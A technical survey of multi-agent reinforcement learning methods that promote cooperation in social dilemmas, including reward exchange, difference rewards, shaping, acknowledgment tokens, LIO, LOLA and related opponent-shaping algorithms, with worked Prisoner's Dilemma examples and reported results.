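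Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level, s*, as the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. It is 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When s* is low, the dilemma is hard, because agents have to give up most of their own reward before they prefer to cooperate. With N agents, s* can't fall below 1/N if cooperation always raises the group's total reward, because at that share every agent receives the group average.

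A game can also have separate thresholds for partial and full cooperation. In an example from the paper, each of N players has $1 and can put some or all of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by k₁ and the rest by a smaller number, k₂, then divides the total equally among the players. A player gains from contributing money that the fund multiplies by k when s, the share of their own reward they keep, is below k/N. With five players, k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2, players who keep between 40% and 60% contribute only the first part, and players who keep less than 40% contribute everything.

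All this assumes that the agents commit to the exchange in advance and cannot back out if their own earnings are high. Contracts can instead tie payments to particular joint actions, but then the agents have to agree on a payment for every joint action in every state.

### Measuring the level in larger games

When a game has a payoff table, the self-interest level follows from a few inequalities. Harvest and Cleanup have no such table, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They used three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and Externality Mushrooms has five agents.

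The researchers deliberately started from selfish behaviour. They first trained independent agents on their own rewards, beginning with a single player and adding others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well, but performance collapsed with five or more because the agents quickly ate everything. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, training for 18 million environment steps at each value. If selfish agents switch to cooperation at some value of s, that is fairly good evidence that no selfish equilibrium remains at that value.

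The table shows the average collective reward over five runs at the values near the threshold.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimate is the largest share whose result is not statistically worse than the best one. This puts the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The Commons Harvest estimate rests on a sharp jump, but the Clean Up estimate is less certain because the result at 0.29 (p = 0.06) counts as worse only under the researchers' lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Under the usual threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimated range.

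Both levels are far below the 2/3 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly because these games have more agents. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward in a group of seven receives about 0.12 of each other agent's reward, so its own points still count about 2.5 times as much as anyone else's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio is 2 at the threshold, because the other agent gains two points for each point a cooperator gives up. The ratio is 2 to 2.5 in Clean Up and 2.5 to 3 in Commons Harvest, so by this measure neither game is a harder dilemma than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

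The exchange also changed how agents divided the work. In a recorded Clean Up run, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

In a check without the gradual training, Willis and colleagues took agents that had only played alone and trained them together at one fixed value of s. Agents that kept all of their own reward failed to cooperate, while agents trained at the estimated level did better than agents trained on the group total. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily which actions earned reward when it keeps a larger share of its own. Agents with a share slightly above the estimate also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the estimate is conservative.

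Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them, and green ones give 2 points divided among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when others eat the new growth, even though red seems the better selfish choice. Ordinary learners missed this delayed benefit unless the researchers added players gradually. When the researchers applied reward exchange to the agents trained this way, results got slightly worse as the agents shared more. These agents already had selfish reasons to eat green mushrooms, so there was no conflict to resolve, and sharing rewards probably made the best selfish strategy harder to learn.

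### Paying for the difference an agent makes

When agents train on the group total, each one's reward also varies with what the others do. Difference rewards remove some of that noise. Let G be the group total. Agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i taking a default action)

The group total is −2 if both agents cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both defect. With defection as the default, agent 1's difference reward is therefore +1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever agent 2 does. With cooperation as the default, the rewards are 0 and −1. Under either default, an agent earns 1 point more by switching to cooperation, and the other agent's behaviour adds no noise to its reward.

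The term subtracted in a difference reward doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any switch that changes the agent's difference reward changes the group total by the same amount. An outcome with the highest possible group total is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, but there may be others. In the two-agent Escape Room, treated as a single move, an agent that goes to the lever or the door while the other stands still lowers the total from 0 to −1. Both agents standing still is therefore also an equilibrium, and difference rewards give neither agent a reason to leave it.

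These difference rewards also don't sum to the group's total reward. When one agent is at the lever and the other leaves by the door, the total is 9. If either had stood still, the total would have been −1, so each agent receives a difference reward of 10, which makes 20 together. This is harmless as a training signal, but two companies that earned 9 between them could not fund payments of 20.

The designer also has to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which is harder. In a payoff table, the designer can look this up in another cell. In the game Cleanup, removing an agent's cleaning changes which apples grow, where the other agents walk and what they do next, so the designer needs a simulator or a good learned model of the game.

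### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is a well-known way to give a learner extra rewards without changing what is best for it. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for states that look promising. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats with a discount factor of 0.95, and the potential is 10 after a round in which the agent cooperated and 0 otherwise. An agent that cooperates once gets a bonus of 9.5. If it defects in the next round, its bonus is −10, which is worth −9.5 when discounted to the earlier round. The two bonuses cancel, and the agent has still lost the point it gave up by cooperating. If it keeps cooperating, it gets 9.5 followed by −0.5 in every later round, which also sums to zero after discounting.

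The same thing happens with any potential. Each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the following step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which no agent can influence. So for any fixed behaviour of the others, shaping changes the value of all an agent's policies equally, and its best reply stays the same. Shaping therefore preserves the set of Nash equilibria, including mutual defection. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko analysed the multi-agent case in a 2011 theoretical paper.

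The proof requires that the potential depends only on the state, that the bonus uses the agents' own discount factor, and that potentials are zero at the end of a finite game or bounded in an endless one. It covers only equilibria, so shaping can still change how learners behave. Tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium in the repeated game, and a well-chosen potential might help agents find it. Shaping might also have helped ordinary learners find the delayed benefit in Externality Mushrooms, although Willis and colleagues did not try it. But a designer who wants to make defection unprofitable has to use payments that the agent keeps.

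### Tokens of thanks

A fixed payment needs someone to judge what deserves it. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, hand that judgement to the agents. In their scheme, called MATE, each agent checks after every step whether things have gone at least as well as it expected. The check is

r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation) ≥ 0

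where V is the agent's own learned estimate of its future reward. The agents then exchange tokens of a fixed size x:

1. An agent that passes the check sends a token to each of its neighbours as thanks. This is a request for acknowledgement, and the token counts as a reward of x for whoever receives it.
2. Each neighbour repeats the check on its own reward plus x. It answers with +x if it passes and with −x if it doesn't.
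3. Each agent adds the largest request and the smallest response it received to its extrinsic reward, and trains on the result.

Only the smallest response counts, so one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise the sender. If agents added up the responses instead, those from satisfied neighbours could outweigh the response from the one that lost out, as Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an extended version of the earlier paper.

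In a Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens of size 1, two agents that have been choosing at random expect −1.5 per round, and no single round changes what they expect from later ones. If both cooperate, each gets −1, which is better than expected. Each then sends a token and answers the other's token with +1, so each ends up with 1. If both defect, neither does better than expected, so neither sends a token. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 0 and sends a token. The exploited agent got −3, and the token raises that only to −2, still below the −1.5 it expected, so it answers with −1.

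| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better by 2 points against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper starts the response term at 0 and then takes a minimum, so an agent never receives a positive response. In that version mutual cooperation gives 0 each, which is still better than exploiting.)

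In this example, with the other agent choosing at random, the token must be larger than 0.5 for cooperation to have the higher expected reward. A token of 1.5 or more makes up for being exploited, at least by the exploited agent's own check. With tokens of size 2, that agent gets −3 + 2 = −1, which passes the check, so it rewards the exploiter. Cooperating still yields a slightly higher reward here, but Phan and colleagues warn that in general agents may learn to "bribe" the others when tokens are much larger than the game's own penalties.

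Expectations also change during training, as the agents learn them from rewards that include the tokens. If two cooperators came to expect 1 per round, an extrinsic reward of −1 would fall below that expectation and they would stop sending tokens. They would then be playing the original game again until their expectations fell. This makes the long-run behaviour hard to derive mathematically, and Phan and colleagues report experiments rather than prove a theorem.

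They used tokens of size 1 and ran each method 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE was among the best methods, with an efficiency similar to that published for Yang and colleagues' learned incentives. A variant in which agents compared each reward with their average so far, without estimating future rewards, fell into mutual defection. It may have failed because a running average rises as soon as tokens arrive, while a value network changes slowly. The simplified check in the example above is closer to this variant, so the example shows how the tokens work but not why the full method succeeds.

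MATE also did best in Coins, with two and with four agents, and in a 12-agent Harvest. When the researchers let one agent ignore some or all of the protocol, cooperation fell in four-agent Coins, where every agent exchanges tokens with every other. The same change did no measurable harm in the larger Harvest game, where agents exchange tokens only with those they can see. Cooperation in Coins also fell when as few as a tenth of messages were lost, but in Harvest it withstood loss rates of up to 40%.

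*MEDIATE* (2024), a follow-up method, describes the need to set MATE's token beforehand as a central limitation. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, add that manually tuned tokens adapt poorly when the environment changes.

### A subsidy for reducing pollution

Even a crude payment can work when one agent's behaviour harms a party that cannot control it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) simulates an agent that travels along a line toward a goal and is rewarded only for getting there quickly. At each step it can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers its own reward but removes some of the accumulated pollution. A second party, the principal, loses reward as pollution builds up and again if any is left at the end.

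The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks at random. Without incentives, it nearly always moved fast, and pollution accumulated. When the principal instead paid a flat subsidy for every detour, roughly enough to make up for the reward the agent lost by taking it, the agent learned to take detours early in each episode. Final pollution fell, and the combined reward of agent and principal rose.

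Helou gives these results only as curves, without the payoffs or the size of the subsidy, so readers can't tell how close the outcome came to the best one. The simulation also has only one learner, so it tests whether a payment can correct a harmful side effect, which is easier than getting several learners to cooperate.

The paper's theorem covers a more elaborate scheme. The principal first searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each state, by offering different amounts and observing the agent's response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this search would find the threshold of 1 for cooperating against a fixed opponent. The principal then uses these minimum payments to learn which actions to pay for. Under the theorem's assumptions, average welfare approaches the highest possible level as the number of episodes grows.

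The assumptions are that the agent's average shortfall from its best policy goes to zero whatever payments it faces, and that exploration keeps visiting every state often enough. As printed, the first assumption compares the agent with the policy that would be best without payments. An agent that ignored all payments would satisfy it, but no payment could steer that agent, so the comparison must include payments for the proof to work. A Q-learner that keeps taking random actions at a constant rate would not satisfy the corrected assumption, because those actions keep reducing its reward.

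## How does an agent learn to reward others by tracking their learning?

A designer who knows the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma can calculate that a payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. An agent that has to discover such a payment faces a delay before it sees the benefit. Suppose one agent in Escape Room pays another 2 points for pulling the lever. The payer loses the 2 points immediately, but the recipient starts pulling the lever reliably only in later episodes, after many policy updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the payment tends to look like a loss.

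Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) to account for this delay. A LIO agent calculates how a small change in the incentives it gives other agents would alter their next policy updates, and how that would affect its own extrinsic reward. It then adjusts the incentives to increase that reward.

### The incentive network

Every LIO agent has two separate networks, an ordinary policy and an incentive network with parameters η. The incentive network takes in the agent's own observation and the actions that all the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a reward for each of them between 0 and a maximum. The researchers set this maximum to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup so that the rewards could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. An agent can't use this network to reward itself, and it can't penalize others because the rewards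 are never negative.

Agent j's total reward at each step is its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it:

rⱼ = rⱼ(extrinsic) + Σᵢ rᵢ→ⱼ

Its policy trains on this total as it would on any other reward. Recipients cannot refuse rewards from other agents, though Yang and colleagues suggest that more intelligent agents might accept only some of them.

### One round of training

Training starts by initialising every agent's policy and incentive network, then repeats these steps:

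1. The agents play an episode with their current policies, paying each other as their incentive networks dictate.
2. Each agent, as a recipient, updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + k Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ|oₜ) Gₜ. Here k is the step size and Gₜ is the discounted sum of agent j's rewards from step t onward, including payments.
3. The agents play a fresh episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent, as a giver, adjusts η to increase its extrinsic reward in the fresh episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first one.
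5. The new policies and incentive networks replace the old ones.

The fresh episode lets the giver measure the effect of its rewards. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that reused the first episode, reweighting it to reflect the new policies. In a two-agent Escape Room with fixed roles, this giver received less reward and gave away more than it needed to.

Step 4 requires the derivative of the giver's extrinsic return Jᵢ with respect to η. The giver's payments affect Jᵢ only by changing what the recipients learn, so the chain rule gives

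dJᵢ/dη = Σⱼ (dθ̂ⱼ/dη) · (dJᵢ/dθ̂ⱼ)

The factor dθ̂ⱼ/dη measures how the recipient's new policy parameters respond to a change in the incentives. Incentives enter the recipient's update only through Gₜ, so this factor equals k Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ|oₜ) · dGₜ/dη. If the giver rewards an action slightly more, the update moves the recipient's policy slightly further toward that action.

The factor dJᵢ/dθ̂ⱼ measures how the giver's return responds to a change in the recipient's new policy. It has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the recipient's actions with the giver's rewards. It is the average of ∇log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ|oⱼ) · Qᵢ, where Qᵢ is the giver's expected extrinsic return after the agents' actions. The giver estimates this factor from the fresh episode.

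The product is a meta-gradient. Following it raises the reward the giver offers for an action when making that action more common would bring the giver more extrinsic reward. The meta-gradient has one term per recipient, so each giver's computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Du and colleagues point out that this calculation requires the other agents' policy parameters. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each giver learns a model of each recipient's policy from the actions it has seen, then simulates the policy update on that model. The giver still needs to know the recipients' observations and rewards. This version also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

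### The Prisoner's Dilemma, step by step

In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the whole process reduces to two short formulas. If agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount u for cooperating and v for defecting, the slope of agent 2's expected reward is u − v − 1, as before. With a step size of k, agent 2's probability of cooperating changes from θ₂ to

θ̂₂ = θ₂ + k(u − v − 1)

so agent 2 cooperates more only if u exceeds v by more than 1.

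Agent 1's extrinsic reward after the updates is −2 − θ̂₁ + 2θ̂₂. Raising u by one point raises θ̂₂ by k and agent 1's reward by 2k, while raising v by one point lowers agent 1's reward by 2k. If the giver's step size is m, each round adds 2km to u and subtracts 2km from v, so u − v grows by 4km per round, whatever the agents' current policies are.

Suppose that both payments start at 1, k is 0.1 and m is 0.5. The gap then starts at 0 and grows by 0.2 per round:

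| Round | u | v | Gap | Cooperation before update | Cooperation after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The first update is the same as for an ordinary learner without incentives, which would stop cooperating after five updates. With incentives, each drop in cooperation is smaller than the last, and cooperation starts to rise in round 7. It is back at 0.50 after round 11 and reaches 1 in round 15. From round 12 on, the formula makes v negative, which penalizes agent 2 for defecting. The incentive network can't make v negative, but if v stays at 0, the gap still grows by 0.1 per round and agent 2 still reaches full cooperation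 in round 15.

Cooperation falls by 0.30 before it recovers, so an agent that starts below 0.30 reaches zero before the gap passes 1. With exact formulas, this only delays the recovery, because the gap keeps growing and eventually makes cooperation rise again. But an agent that learns from sampled play can get stuck at zero, because if it never cooperates, it never receives the reward for cooperating, and the giver never learns what cooperation would be worth.

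Yang and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of exploration. With probability ε, each agent picks an action at random instead of following its policy. In their Prisoner's Dilemma runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 5,000 of 60,000 episodes, so even at the end, each of the two actions had at least a 0.5% chance of being chosen.

The agents played repeated games and could see the previous round. Across 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum joint reward of −2 per round. But when a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself.

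### How far the proof reaches

Yang and colleagues use these formulas to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a two-player game without memory. The proof assumes exact gradients and payments that aren't deducted from the giver's reward. They describe larger games as hard to analyse because every agent's policy and payments change together and each depends on the others' learning.

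The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually convenient, because the other agent's cooperation is always worth exactly 2 points to the giver. In the two-agent Escape Room, by contrast, the other agent's pulling the lever is worth 11 points to an agent on its way to the door (10 instead of −1) and nothing to an agent that stays put. So a giver that rarely tries the door will see little benefit from rewarding the other agent for pulling the lever. The proof doesn't cover cases like this, where what a giver learns to reward depends on its own actions.

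The assumption that payments are free matters even more. In general, the giver subtracts c·L from its objective, where L is the discounted sum of its payments in the first episode and c is a weight. This cost applies only to the incentive network, because the policy doesn't decide what to pay. Yang and colleagues report that weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. Too large a weight drove payments to zero before they had any effect, while a weight of zero risks wasteful payments. In Escape Room they set the weight to 1, but gave the cost a separate optimiser with a tenth of the learning rate.

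The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the weight has to be so small. Suppose again that k is 0.1 and that agent 2 cooperates half the time. Raising u by one point raises agent 2's probability of cooperating by 0.1 after the next update, which is worth 0.2 per round to agent 1. But it also increases what agent 1 gives by an average of 0.5 per round, because agent 2 collects u in half of the rounds. Agent 1 would therefore lower u if the weight were above 0.4. If k were 0.001, the limit would be 0.004.

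This comparison undervalues payments because it weighs their full cost against the benefit from a single policy update, even though the recipient's changed behavior carries over into later rounds. Yang and colleagues list the longer-term effect of incentives as an open question and suggest calculating the gradient through a sequence of recipient updates.

In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), payments are instead a share of the giver's reward. Each agent learns weights that divide its reward between itself and each of the others, and it trains them through the recipients' policy updates, much as LIO does. If agent 1 passes a share w of its reward to agent 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agent 2 keeps all of its own, agent 2 loses one point by cooperating and gains 2w, so it has a reason to cooperate once w is above one half.

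### LOLA: steering others through actions

LIO builds on an earlier method that has no payments at all. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues let agents influence each other's learning through the way they play. An ordinary learner changes its policy to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent instead increases

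V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = k∇₂V₂

which is its expected return after the other agent's next policy update. Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to the two agents' parameters. If the anticipated update is small, LOLA changes θ₁ in the direction

∇₁V₁ + k(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the shaping term, which combines how agent 1's policy changes the direction of agent 2's learning with how valuable that learning is to agent 1.

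In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping term is zero. Agent 2's slope is −1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 cannot change the direction of agent 2's update, and two LOLA agents learn to defect, as they would without the term. LIO can succeed in this game because its payments change agent 2's slope.

LOLA needs a repeated game in which agents can respond to each other's moves. Let a be agent 1's reciprocity and b its forgiveness (its chances of cooperating after agent 2 cooperated and after agent 2 defected). If agent 2 cooperates with the same probability θ₂ in every round, the slope of its average reward per round is

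−1 + 2γ(a − b)

since cooperating costs it 1 point now and, if a is larger than b, makes agent 1 more likely to cooperate in the next round.

Suppose a, b and θ₂ all start at 0.5, with an anticipated step size of 0.2 and the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used. An ordinary learner would lower both a and b, each with a slope of −0.48. The shaping term adds 0.77 to the slope on a and subtracts 0.77 from the slope on b, for totals of about +0.29 and −1.25. Agent 1 therefore becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation and less likely to cooperate after defection, which moves it toward tit-for-tat.

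This matches what Foerster and colleagues observed. With exact gradients, LOLA agents behaved consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for ordinary learners. With gradients estimated from sampled play, the LOLA figures were 66% and −1.17. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner scored −1.54. A more elaborate agent that modelled its opponent as a LOLA agent gained no advantage, scoring −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each.

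LOLA depends heavily on access to the other agent's parameters. In Coins, LOLA agents with this access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

A LOLA agent also wrongly treats its opponent as an ordinary learner when the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The derivation by Foerster and colleagues also drops a term, the effect of agent 1's policy on how strongly agent 2's parameters affect agent 1's return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) finds that stable learning requires this term.

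LIO avoids part of this problem. A LIO agent's policy is an ordinary learner, so a giver's model of how it updates is correct. The term missing from LOLA would be zero in LIO, because the incentives an agent gives are never counted in its own reward. A LIO giver also waits for the recipients to update instead of predicting the outcome. But it doesn't anticipate changes in the other agents' incentive networks, which are learning at the same time.

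More recent methods still model other agents but try to use only what anyone could observe. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) studies groups in which agents earn reputations and spread gossip. Each agent uses only public observations to fit private models of how its peers judge others. It then calculates gradients through these models to estimate how an action today will affect its reputation, and later its reward, through several other agents.

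### Looking beyond the next update

Anticipating more updates can make LOLA perform worse. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* tests this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with every payoff 2 points higher than in the running example. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead. When they looked many updates ahead, both got low rewards because each tried to extort the other, meaning to make the other cooperate while often defecting itself.

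The paper attributes this to where the prediction starts. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that begins with the other agent's current parameters. After a few updates, the simulated learner still resembles the real opponent, which resists exploitation. After 20 updates, it has become much easier to exploit, so the LOLA agent prepares for an opponent unlike the one it faces.

The researchers' own method, COALA-PG, does not simulate these updates. Its agent plays many episodes in a row and keeps all of them in memory, while ordinary learners update their policies between episodes. The agent then trains on its total reward over the whole sequence. If cooperating in one episode makes a learner more cooperative in the next, this total includes the benefit, so the method does not need the derivative of anyone's policy update or access to the other agents' parameters.

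The agent has to assign credit correctly when learners train on batches. Suppose a learner plays 100 games in parallel and then makes one update from all of them. An action in one game contributes only about a hundredth of that update, but the update affects all 100 games in the next episode. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with a hundredth of the remaining reward in its own game, plus the later reward averaged over all 100 games, and sums the gradients from all the games. An earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), gives too much weight to the current episode, and agents trained with its rule in the same experiments ended up defecting.

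COALA-PG agents extorted ordinary learners. But when two of these extortionate agents played each other and kept learning, they began to cooperate, because each one's policies made cooperation the other's best response. Cooperation also emerged in populations that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents, but in populations of only learning-aware agents, everyone kept defecting. The researchers think this happened because these agents had no simpler agents to watch learn, and so had no experience of reciprocity changing what others do.

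This makes ordinary learners part of the method. Training also requires opponents that can start over many times, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but not when the opponents belong to other companies.

### Rewarding reciprocity directly

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) avoid both long training sequences and models of how others learn. They use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent, called a Reciprocator, that gets an extra reward for returning favours and harms.

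The extra reward depends on value influence. An action's value influence on another agent is that agent's expected return after the action, minus its expected return averaged over the actions the acting agent could have taken. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate half the time, and we ignore later rounds, cooperating has a value influence of +1 on the other agent and defecting has a value influence of −1.

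The Reciprocator keeps a running balance, to which it adds the influence it receives and from which it subtracts the influence it exerts. At each step, its extra reward is

balance so far × influence of its current action on the other agent

Suppose the other agent cooperates in the first round and the Reciprocator defects. The balance is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an extra 2 points for cooperating and loses 2 for defecting. This outweighs the 1 point it would gain by defecting. If the first-round roles are reversed, the balance is −2 and the extra reward favours defection. The other agent therefore tends to earn more after it cooperates than after it defects, so its policy updates lead it to cooperate.

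The table shows what happened when Zhou and colleagues paired different agents with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agent | Agent's reward per round | Ordinary learner's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

M-FOS earned the most for itself but left the learner barely better off than under mutual defection. The Reciprocator brought both agents' scores close to −1, the score for mutual cooperation. Two Reciprocators also learned to cooperate in Coins, where they earned about 8 points per 32 steps. Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 for LOLA agents that estimated each other's policies.

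In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles as a side effect of the method. Once the other agent always cooperates, its actions match what the Reciprocator expects, so their measured influence falls to zero. The Reciprocator then drifts back toward defection, the other agent responds, and the extra reward pulls the Reciprocator back to cooperation. Zhou and colleagues also had to choose the weight of the extra reward by hand, and the method assumes that agents can see each other's rewards.

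*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a related formula, Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The formula adds the other agents' advantages to an agent's own, weighted by how much better than expected the agent has done so far. An agent that has done better than expected therefore favours actions that help the others, and one that has done worse favours actions that hurt them. The formula works with more than two agents and in games too large for a payoff table.

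### Learning the learning rule

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many of these methods against each other in a tournament. They first tried to reproduce each method's published results. They reproduced the Reciprocator's results for the Prisoner's Dilemma only with its released code, not with the formula in its paper. They could not reproduce the results of Advantage Alignment or of LOQA, a method that tries to influence others' estimates of the value of their actions, so they left both out of the tournament.

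In the tournament's Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator scored about the same as an ordinary learner: 0.16 on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. It came first in Chicken and last in both Stag Hunt and Coins. Zhou and colleagues' results against ordinary learners may still be right, but they don't generalize to a wider range of opponents and games.

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, replaces the ordinary policy update with a learned one. After every match of 20 rounds, a network takes as input what happened in each situation, including how often the opponent cooperated and what the agent earned. It outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in that situation. The network's parameters stay fixed while the agent plays.

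The researchers train this network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches. They add random variations to its updates and reinforce those that lead to a higher return in later matches. At first, 40% of the training weight goes to matches against copies of the agent, 40% to matches against ordinary learners, and the rest to matches against agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later rounds add opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule. After training, the agent no longer needs simulated opponents and uses only its own experience and payoffs.

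Against an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS ended up defecting in most rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. When each run was replayed with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its high cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy along the way. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and agents from separate training runs did similarly well together.

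DUOS had the highest average score of the four methods that entered all five games. It came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because the tournament ranked methods by total reward, not by wins. These results are probably the best current evidence that an agent can shape others without access to their parameters or rewards, but the method's designers ran the tournament, and most of the games had two actions.

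DUOS was less successful in Coins. The game has too many situations for a separate adjustment in each one, so DUOS used a simpler rule that multiplies an ordinary policy update by a number between −1 and 1. Training settled on a multiplier of about 1, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping. Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work.

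## Does a planner that learns incentives need to model how agents learn?

A planner sees the effect of its payments only after the recipients update their policies, as does an agent that pays another agent. The planner doesn't strictly need a model of those updates, but it needs some way to connect a payment with what the recipients do afterwards.

### Why an ordinary learner misses the effect

Suppose a planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to maximise the sum of extrinsic rewards. It chooses between paying each agent 1.5 for cooperating and paying nothing. The agents cooperate half the time and see the payment only after they act. The expected total for that round is therefore −3 either way.

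The payment affects the agents' behavior after their next update. With a step size of 0.1, paid agents raise their probability of cooperating to 0.55, for an expected total of −2.9, while unpaid agents lower it to 0.40, for a total of −3.2. But an ordinary policy gradient evaluates each payment using only the rewards from the episode in which the planner made it, and those are the same on average with or without the payment. If the planner also counts its spending, paying looks worse by 1.5 points per round, and the planner learns to stop paying.

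In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), social welfare V(θ₁, …, θ_N) depends on the agents' policy parameters but not directly on the planner's parameters θₚ. Its derivative with respect to θₚ is therefore zero unless the calculation includes the agents' updates.

A planner that does not model how agents learn can still succeed by luck. A payment in one episode may make agents more cooperative in a later one, and the planner may happen to repeat the payment just as the resulting reward arrives. It then reinforces the right payment, even though the earlier payment caused the reward.

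### Anticipating one update

Baumann and colleagues adapted LOLA for a central planner that adds a reward or penalty to each agent's payoff after seeing everyone's actions. The planner maximises V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N), the welfare expected after every agent's next update. For small updates, the gradient with respect to the planner's parameters is approximately

Σᵢ kᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ∇ᵢV

where kᵢ is agent i's step size and Vᵢᵖ is the reward it expects from the planner. As in LIO, the first factor measures how the incentives alter the agent's update, and the second measures the effect of the agent's policy, here on welfare.

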